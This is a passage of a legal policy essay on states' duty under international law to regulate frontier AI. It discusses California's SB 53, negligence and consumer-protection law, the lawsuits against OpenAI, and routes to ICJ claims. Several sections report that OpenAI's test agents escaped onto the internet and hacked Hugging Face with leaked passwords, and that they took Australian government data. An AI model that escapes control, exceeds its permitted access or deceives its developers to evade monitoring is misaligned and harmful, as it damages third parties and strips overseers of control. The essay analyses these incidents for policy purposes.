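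New York nearly avoided this problem. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers gave up that prohibition when the bill was rewritten. New York and California also both dropped mandatory outside evaluation, according to CSIS, although Illinois has since required it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of California's SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

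The penalties are also small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. In the earlier example of two competing companies, each could earn at least $2 billion more by racing than by being cautious, so a $1 million fine would not change either company's decision.

The reporting rules also had a serious gap. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face. The incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, according to Politico reporting cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Under the law, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The public found out because OpenAI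 chose to disclose the attack. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, then asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

There is a good case for SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by thirteen researchers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials some means of checking it. This fits the ICJ's requirement that states actively seek the science they need to judge a risk. But *Trust but Verify* also states that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

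### When a promise helps define reasonable care

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, even without a regulator, because American courts judge negligence partly by what similar companies do. One of their examples is a framework for managing AI risks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency. If a developer ignored it and someone was hurt, the victim's lawyer could cite the framework as evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done.

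Common practice is only evidence, though, and a whole industry can be careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which tugboats without working radio receivers missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Most tugs had no radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. A developer might therefore still be liable even if it showed that its competitors' frameworks were just as weak.

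The judge, Learned Hand, turned this reasoning into a formula in a 1947 case. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. It would prevent an expected loss of $500 million a year (0.0005 × $1 trillion). That is ten times its cost, so a court should find a company negligent for not adopting it.

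But suppose the company has assets of only $50 billion. It can never pay more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected compensation by 0.0005 × $50 billion, or $25 million a year. If it cares only about money, it will leave the safeguard out and save $25 million. Liability therefore works much less well for the catastrophes that most concern international law than it does for accidents a company can pay for.

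Nuclear power has the same difficulty. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the United States requires reactor operators to carry insurance but caps what they owe after an accident. The insurance now totals about $16 billion, while the Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at roughly ten times as much. Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself. They still consider the Act a useful model, because a government could offer limited liability to developers that earn a safety certificate from a federal body.

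Compulsory insurance would help for another reason. An insurer has its own money at stake and would want to inspect a developer's safeguards before anything went wrong. Otherwise, negligence law mostly works after the harm, and only if a victim can afford to sue and prove what caused the injury. That would be especially hard for someone abroad whose attacker had used a stolen or misused model. (Here too the nuclear industry offers a precedent, since operators with inadequate security can be liable for what third parties do.)

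A host state could cite its negligence law as evidence that developers aren't wholly free to be careless, but not as evidence that anybody was monitoring them.

### When a broken promise misleads the public

Consumer protection law enforces promises more directly, because a company that publicly claims to take a precaution and doesn't take it may be deceiving its customers. In the United States, the main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It has long applied this power to companies' privacy policies. For example, Facebook voluntarily promised its users control over their data, and the FTC accused it of breaking such promises and put it under an order in 2012. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC found that it had violated the order.

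Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over the dangers their technology may pose to consumers' digital security. CBS News and ABC News reported on 30 September that the commission had confirmed this. The investigation is conduct by the federal government, and it gives officials a legal means of getting information that developers might not volunteer.

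This law can also protect people abroad, an unusual advantage for a state that owes duties to its neighbours. Since 2006, the FTC has been able to pursue deceptive practices that affect foreign commerce if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States, and to seek compensation for foreign victims.

The main weakness of deception law is that a company can avoid a charge by promising less. A developer that says nothing about testing for biological weapons misleads nobody when it fails to test for them. The FTC's power over unfair practices partly closes this gap, since it covers substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC use that power against a hotel company with poor data security. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It usually has to obtain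 an order and then catch the company breaking it, which took seven years with Facebook.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

Two lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco show how these general laws might apply to a frontier developer. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed one on 29 September 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* quotes LASST's claim that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law".

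The legal argument was less straightforward than that, as set out in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST had to combine three statutes:

- California's computer-crime law forbids anyone to access a computer system "knowingly and without permission", or cause someone else to.
- The Unfair Competition Law allows a plaintiff who has suffered an injury to sue over a business practice that breaks another law.
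- A section of the civil code, in force since January 2026, prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".

"Knowingly" may be the hardest part to prove. The new section stops OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, but it doesn't prove what OpenAI knew. LASST therefore relies on a sequence of events. The complaint says the agents reached the internet by 26 May through a flaw in an internal software tool and had taken control of it by 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. On 10 and 11 July, the agents used leaked passwords to break into Hugging Face. If the dates are right, OpenAI probably had good reason to expect more trouble, but a judge could still find it did not know about this particular break-in.

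LASST also had to show that it had been injured, although the agents had hacked somebody else. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public instead of doing other work. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST's founder said the non-profit had sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

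California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need to show any injury to his own office when he filed the other suit on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal term for endangering the community. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, OpenAI's voluntary statements about safety will have helped make it liable.

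OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem found at "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Other developers' models have also broken into outside systems. But the tugboat case suggests that a failing isn't necessarily excusable just because it is common. OpenAI's reply also weakens the United States' position under international law, because it implies that the danger is widespread.

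In *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of any wrongful profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties depend greatly on what counts as a violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the total is $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but it would be $2.5 billion if a million users read a misleading statement and each reader counted as a violation.

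A state trying to prove its diligence can use the suits as evidence of enforcement, especially Bonta's, because a public official brought it, but they are poor evidence of monitoring. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed the company in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI responded mostly with public information and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive.

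The agents had also taken data from Australian government websites, as Stanciuc notes, so the incident had already affected another country. A Californian court order might prevent another such incident but could not undo what had already happened.

### Setting a minimum

The remaining step is for the state to decide how safe a model must be while leaving technical experts to work out how to test it. This is a stronger form of co-regulation, in which companies and outside specialists write the detailed rules and the state makes them enforceable. (The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is one example of a stronger design than SB 53, and licensing would be stronger still.)

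California has begun to move in this direction. In 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks* calls the country's first framework for independent safety assessments of AI systems. Another new law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The law partly settles who will audit the auditors, which the White House accord left open.

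On 18 September, two years after vetoing a tougher bill, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop further safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the agencies' November recommendations, starting with the principle that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

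The shutdown power reverses a recent trend. A CSIS analysis covering the period to June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face attack, found that compulsory shutdown provisions had lost support and that none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one.

These recommendations are not yet law. If California adopts them, it will have something close to what the ICJ described, at least for developers within its jurisdiction.

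Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who advised Newsom, has long argued that governments should set the required outcomes and license private bodies to regulate companies. These bodies might hire better experts and update their tests faster than an agency could, but they might also compete for business by being lenient. A state that uses them has to check their work and be willing to revoke their licences, or it will be relying on them to regulate themselves, as it relied on the developers before.

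### Three states and one dangerous model

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can help people with basic scientific training plan the steps needed to make a dangerous virus. In the test, 5% succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it. The developer has committed in its framework to hold back any model that raises the success rate above 15%, but a competitor is about to release a similar model.

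State A relies on pledges. The developer raises its limit to 25%, says that competition left it no choice, and releases the model. Officials may object, but they have no rule to apply.

State B has a law like SB 53. The developer would break the law by releasing the model while its limit was still 15%, so it first raises the limit to 25%, publishes its reasons and then releases the model legally. Officials at least learn what happened, and the embarrassment of explaining the change might have deterred a more cautious company.

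In State C, a statute prohibits the release of any model that would significantly help an untrained person make a weapon that could kill many people. A panel of independent experts wrote the test for this and set the limit on the success rate at 10%. The developer must send its results to an agency, which can inspect the company and repeat the test. The agency blocks the release until better safeguards bring the rate below 10%. If the experts find a better test, they can adopt it without asking the legislature.

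The courts' opinions on climate change and pollution provide five elements for judging these states: rules, monitoring, enforcement, administrative control, and gathering scientific information. The table is based on the assumption that the duty of prevention covers this danger and requires some binding rules.

| Element | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Clearly missing | Arguable: the duty is binding, but the company sets the standard | Clearly present |
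| Monitoring | Arguable if officials test models by agreement, otherwise clearly missing | Arguable: officials receive reports but may be unable to check them | Clearly present if inspections take place |
| Enforcement | Clearly missing | Arguable: officials can punish a broken promise but not a weak one | Clearly present if penalties are large enough to matter |
| Administrative control | Clearly missing | Probably missing, because nobody can hold back a model | Clearly present |
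| Information gathering | Arguable, and dependent on companies' goodwill | Arguable, and better if the law covers unreleased models | Clearly present |

If the assumption behind the table holds, State A fails to meet its duty. Its best defence would be to challenge that assumption by arguing that the ICJ has not yet required binding rules outside environmental law. It could also point to its courts and consumer protection agency, since almost every country has some law behind industry pledges. This would strengthen its case on enforcement, but those laws would probably not have stopped the release.

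State B is the hardest case. It could argue that it passed a law that binds companies, and that the ICJ left states some choice of means. This would probably satisfy a court if the developers' frameworks were good. But ITLOS, interpreting the law of the sea convention, said that states may not treat whatever measures they deem necessary as sufficient. It would be strange if a state could avoid that limit by enforcing whatever measures its companies deem necessary. The European Court of Human Rights has also said that regulations on dangerous activities must make practical protective measures compulsory, but State B's law makes them compulsory only for as long as the company wants.

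State B could fix much of this with a short amendment that lists the dangers every framework must cover, forbids companies from weakening a limit without an official's approval, and lets the state's agency see test results for models still in training. Developers would still write most of the technical detail.

State C has the right law, but a court would also ask whether the state applies it. If the agency had three employees and accepted every result without checking, State C would be repeating the mistake American aviation officials made with the Boeing 737 MAX. A vigilant State B might then protect its neighbours better than State C.

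### Relying on pledges for a time

A poorer state has the best excuse for relying on pledges at first. Suppose a small country has one frontier developer and nobody in government who can evaluate its models. The ICJ would not expect that country to build a testing institute at once. But under paragraph 292 of the climate opinion, limited means do not justify undue delay, and some useful steps cost very little. The country could require the developer to share every safety report it gives to California or the EU. It could also accept tests by a foreign institute or ask another government for help. Lack of money would hardly excuse a state that did none of these things.

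A rich state can use pledges only while it is preparing something better. No court has said how long that may take, but recent laws in California and New York give a rough idea. California's governor vetoed the state's first frontier AI bill in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, and the law took effect three months after that. New York's law will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it. A first law can therefore be ready within one or two years, even when companies lobby against it and lawmakers have to compromise.

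The American federal government has taken longer. Congress still has not passed a frontier AI law almost three and a half years after companies made interim pledges to the White House. The time alone doesn't prove undue delay, because the government used some of it to develop an executive order that a later president revoked and some to build a testing centre. But the pledges are harder to describe as temporary when the president opposes the law that would replace them.

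How long a state can reasonably delay also depends on what happens in the meantime. It has less time if models become more dangerous, developers weaken their frameworks, or an accident shows how the promised safeguards can fail. In the Istanbul rubbish tip case, the authorities had two years' warning and still did too little. After July 2026, the United States had a similarly specific warning about AI agents that escape during testing.

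A government can make its good faith easier to prove by setting a date when a simple legal rule will replace the pledges, such as a ban on releasing models that no outside body has tested. It can also use emergency powers in the meantime. The White House accord sets deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027, but only for the companies, not for the government to propose a law.

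## How could a breach be proved, and before which court?

A state that relies on pledges for too long may breach its duty of prevention, but another state would have to prove the breach. No international court could currently hear most such claims against the United States. Suppose an AI agent built by an American developer shuts down hospitals in another country and patients die. The injured state would have to prove that the United States had a duty to prevent this kind of harm, that American officials should have known about a serious risk, and that they failed to take a reasonable measure against it. To obtain compensation, it would also have to show that this failure caused the deaths.

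Since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a claimant could fairly easily show that officials should have known about the risk. The measure the United States failed to take might be compulsory outside testing. It could not avoid responsibility by arguing that testing would have failed anyway, because the International Court of Justice (2007) rejected that defence in the Bosnian genocide case.

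In the same judgment, however, the ICJ said that a state is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take the measures within its power. Forlati, in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads this as limiting responsibility to manifest breaches. In its climate opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (United Nations, 2025), the ICJ used nearly the same test but left out "manifestly" without explaining why. If the omission was deliberate, a claimant no longer has to show that the failure was glaring.

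### Does something have to go wrong first?

Under article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event "when the event occurs". The ICJ applied this rule in paragraph 431 of the genocide judgment. A state must act as soon as it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, but it is responsible for failing to act only if genocide follows. By the same reasoning, a government that ignores a known danger from frontier AI ought to act now but commits no breach until the harm occurs, even if the first harm could be catastrophic.

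Some duties help to prevent harm without being duties to prevent an event, so a state can breach them before any harm occurs. Before its pulp mill opened, Uruguay had already breached its treaty duties to inform and negotiate. In 2015 the ICJ reached a similar result under customary law, holding that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the environmental impact of a road before building it beside a river on its border with Nicaragua. It did so even though Nicaragua had failed to prove significant harm. If a court extended this duty beyond the environment, a host state that never had a dangerous model assessed might be in breach before the model harmed anyone.

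It is less clear whether a state can breach a duty to regulate before any harm occurs. The ICJ said in 2025 that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act, such as failing to regulate emissions, "whether the act causes harm or not". But greenhouse gases had already done a great deal of harm, and the Court left the timing of a breach to be decided case by case. Besson explains that responsibility does not generally require injury, but that under a duty of prevention it does require the event itself to occur. A government could also point out that the ICJ described a national system of regulation as part of due diligence, not as a separate duty.

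A court could therefore uphold or reject an early claim against a state with no relevant rules. If a state has rules that turn out to be too weak, a claimant will probably have to wait until harm occurs. One dissenting judge in *Pulp Mills* (International Court of Justice, 2010) would have allowed earlier claims. The judge thought Uruguay had breached its duty to protect the river when it authorised mills at such a vulnerable site, before the first mill started operating.

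An early claim could at most produce a declaration and an order to comply. There is also the question of who may sue when nobody has been hurt. On climate change, the ICJ said that any state may demand that another stop its breach, because all states share an interest in the atmosphere, but that only an injured state can claim compensation for itself. A state could make the same argument about loss of control over AI, which might threaten everyone, but the argument would be harder to make about a cyberattack on one country's hospitals.

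The event that the duty is meant to prevent may already have happened to Australia, since OpenAI's agents took data from its government websites. But Australia would have to show that the intrusion was serious enough for the duty to cover it.

### What Argentina could not prove

The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) shows that extensive scientific evidence may not be enough to win a case. Both countries submitted a great deal of it. Argentina blamed the mill for an algal bloom in February 2009, several toxic chemicals in the water, and dioxins in a fish. The Court found no clear link between the mill and any of these. Nutrient levels in the river were high both before and after the bloom, and one group of chemicals had exceeded the legal limit long before the mill opened. Uruguay also produced sworn statements from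 company officials that the mill had never used the detergents Argentina suspected.

The Court found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had lacked due diligence or that the mill had harmed the river. The judges voted thirteen to one against Uruguay on its procedural duties, but eleven to three in its favour on pollution. Argentina had asked the Court to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill and pay compensation for losses in tourism and farming, but it received only a declaration that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules.

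In *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, Maljean-Dubois and Richard criticise the Court for artificially separating procedural from substantive duties, which ruled out any better remedy. They have a point, because a state that learns of a project too late loses its best chance to change it. But Argentina had not proved any pollution, so it would have struggled to win compensation for it anyway.

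Two other dissenting judges thought the Court should have appointed its own experts instead of weighing the two sides' scientific evidence by itself. The Court has the power to do this and has used it in later cases. The Court would be wise to use it again in a dispute over whether an AI model was dangerous.

### Evidence in company hands

A state complaining about AI would need records that it mostly does not have:

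| What it must show | Useful evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| A particular model did the damage | Logs of the model's actions, account records, traces on the victim's computers | The developer, cloud companies and the victim |
| Officials should have known of the risk | Published safety reports, incident reports, government test results | Partly public, the rest with the government and developers |
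| A reasonable measure was available | Other developers' safeguards, other countries' laws | Mostly public |
| The measure would probably have worked | Internal tests, repeats of the incident with the safeguard in place | The developer |

The effect of a safeguard on an AI incident can be easier to test than the effect of a mill on a river. Nobody could rerun the River Uruguay without the mill, but a developer that has kept the model can repeat an incident many times, with and without the safeguard. An outsider needs the developer's cooperation to do the same.

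In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice left the burden of proof on Argentina but said Uruguay should cooperate by providing the evidence it had. A court can also draw inferences from circumstantial evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ let Britain rely on such evidence more freely because Albania had exclusive control of the territory where the proof lay. A claimant could make the same argument against a host state that has the power to demand a developer's records but never uses it. The Court is cautious about drawing such inferences, however. In the genocide case, Serbia submitted military records with passages blacked out, and the Court declined to ask for the full versions. The United States could likewise cite national security, and developers already redact much of what their outside reviewers find.

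American courts offer another way to get records, because a federal statute lets them order people and companies in the United States to provide evidence for use in an international tribunal. The Gambia used it to request Facebook's records on Myanmar officials for its genocide case against Myanmar at the ICJ. A judge ordered the company to hand over material in 2021, but another judge overturned much of that order because a privacy law protected the communications. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may also make internal documents public.

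The claim that the host state had no adequate rules depends least on companies' cooperation, because statutes are public. It is also the claim most likely to face the argument about timing.

### Would the precaution have worked?

A state can prove a breach and still receive no compensation. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the ICJ held that it could award compensation only if it could conclude "with a sufficient degree of certainty" that Serbia would have averted the Srebrenica massacre by meeting its obligations. The court could not conclude this, so Bosnia received only a declaration of the breach.

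Suppose compulsory testing would have cut the chance of the hospital attack from 10% to 4%. Given that the attack happened, there is about a 60% chance that testing would have prevented it, since (10 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.6. A court that requires only that something be more likely than not would accept this. The ICJ has never said what probability is "sufficient", but its reasoning in the genocide case suggests that it might require a higher one.

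Competition between countries makes the problem worse. If the attackers could have used an equally dangerous Chinese model, the United States can argue that its own rules would have changed nothing, and China could have argued the same if they had used its model. Besson criticises the ICJ's test and describes an alternative from the theory of accident law, under which a failure is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to cause the harm. The American model, the attackers and the hospitals' weak security were together enough to cause the harm, and the model was a necessary part of that set. The failure to regulate it would therefore count as a cause, whatever China had done.

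The ICJ has since become somewhat more flexible. In 2022, it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million, partly for harm that armed groups caused in a district Uganda had occupied. Uganda had to prove that its own failures had not caused the harm there. An occupying army has far more control over a district than a government has over an AI company's customers, so the case is a limited precedent. But in its climate opinion, the court confirmed that the causal link required can vary with the rule broken and the type of injury, and that a state does not escape responsibility merely because the harm had other causes.

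### Finding a court

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. Some states have accepted its jurisdiction in advance for legal disputes in general. The United States withdrew its acceptance in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it for supporting armed rebels. It has also never joined the law of the sea convention, so other countries cannot sue it under that convention before ITLOS. China has not accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction either. Britain has, but it excludes disputes with current and former members of the Commonwealth, such as Australia and India.

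A claimant could look for a treaty that sends disputes to the ICJ. Argentina and Bosnia both had one. Germany sued the United States over the LaGrand execution under a protocol to a treaty on consular relations, but the United States left that protocol in 2005. Some older American commercial treaties, including those with Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, still send disputes to the ICJ. These treaties mainly protect trade and the treatment of each country's citizens and businesses in the other, so a claim over an attack on a Dutch hospital would be hard to bring under them.

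The Biological Weapons Convention is a much better fit for one of the gravest risks, because it obliges each member to prevent the development of biological weapons anywhere under its jurisdiction. But it has no clause that lets members take disputes to a court. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

A new advisory opinion from the ICJ is probably the most promising way to get a ruling. No state could veto the General Assembly's request for one, and the court delivered its 2025 climate opinion less than two and a half years after the request. The court could say whether the duty requires binding rules for dangerous activities outside environmental law. It would probably not say whether the United States had broken the duty, since it declined to judge any individual state in the climate opinion.

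Human rights bodies offer less. The United States has accepted that some other governments may complain about it to the UN Human Rights Committee, but states have avoided using this procedure, and it cannot produce a binding judgment. Individuals can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, but it can only make recommendations to the United States. The Commission declined in 2006 to take up an Inuit petition about American greenhouse gas emissions. Victims abroad would also have to show that the United States had jurisdiction over them. The ICJ confirmed in 2025 that the treaty on civil and political rights can apply outside a state's territory, but it did not settle when.

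Domestic courts have done more for the climate. Avila, Campos and colleagues, in a guide for climate lawyers, point to national and regional courts that have found governments' climate policies unlawful, and explain how to use the ICJ's opinion in such cases. These suits work best when people sue their own government in a country whose judges are willing to review policy. American federal courts have been much less willing, and they dismissed a long-running climate case that young people brought against the federal government. If a foreign victim sued the United States in the victim's own country, the court would usually have to dismiss the case because of state immunity. Suing the developer is easier, but the judgment would not decide whether the government had done its duty.

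That leaves diplomacy, which has sometimes led to compensation. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and its crew. The United States paid Japan $2 million the next year without admitting liability. Two governments can also agree after the damage is done to let a tribunal decide, as Canada and the United States did over the smelter at Trail. If talks fail, an injured state may suspend some of its own obligations to the other state, within limits, though a small country might not risk doing so against the United States. Suspension is allowed only in response to an actual breach, so the dispute over timing matters outside court too.

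### A duty without a judge

The duty binds the United States even if nobody can sue. The ICJ has said repeatedly that a state remains responsible for breaking international law whether or not it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. International law has always depended heavily on rules that no court can enforce, and states mostly follow them because they want others to do the same. In 2021, for example, President Biden told President Putin that the United States expected Russia to act against ransomware gangs on its territory even if Russia's government had not sponsored them. Having made that demand, the United States will find it awkward to deny that it has a similar duty when American AI agents attack computers abroad.

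A court judgment does not guarantee compliance. Albania lost *Corfu Channel* in 1949 and did not agree to pay until 1992. The United States never paid Nicaragua and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the ICJ's judgment.

Still, the duty has much less practical effect without a court. A company facing a lawsuit has to budget for losing, whereas a White House lawyer can advise that the duty is arguable and that no judge is likely to rule on it. Points such as how much legislation the ICJ requires stay unclear, so each government can adopt the reading it prefers. As a result, the duty matters mainly to officials and legislators who already want rules, and to other governments looking for a principled way to ask for them.

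An advisory opinion may matter more over time. In 2019 the ICJ advised that Britain should end its administration of the Chagos Islands, which Mauritius claimed. Britain replied that the opinion was not binding. Mauritius kept citing it, including before an ITLOS chamber that treated it as settling the question of sovereignty, and in 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand the islands over. Britain had other reasons too, including the future of a military base there, and the opinion concerned Mauritius's own territory. A country worried about American AI would first have to persuade the General Assembly to request an opinion from the ICJ.
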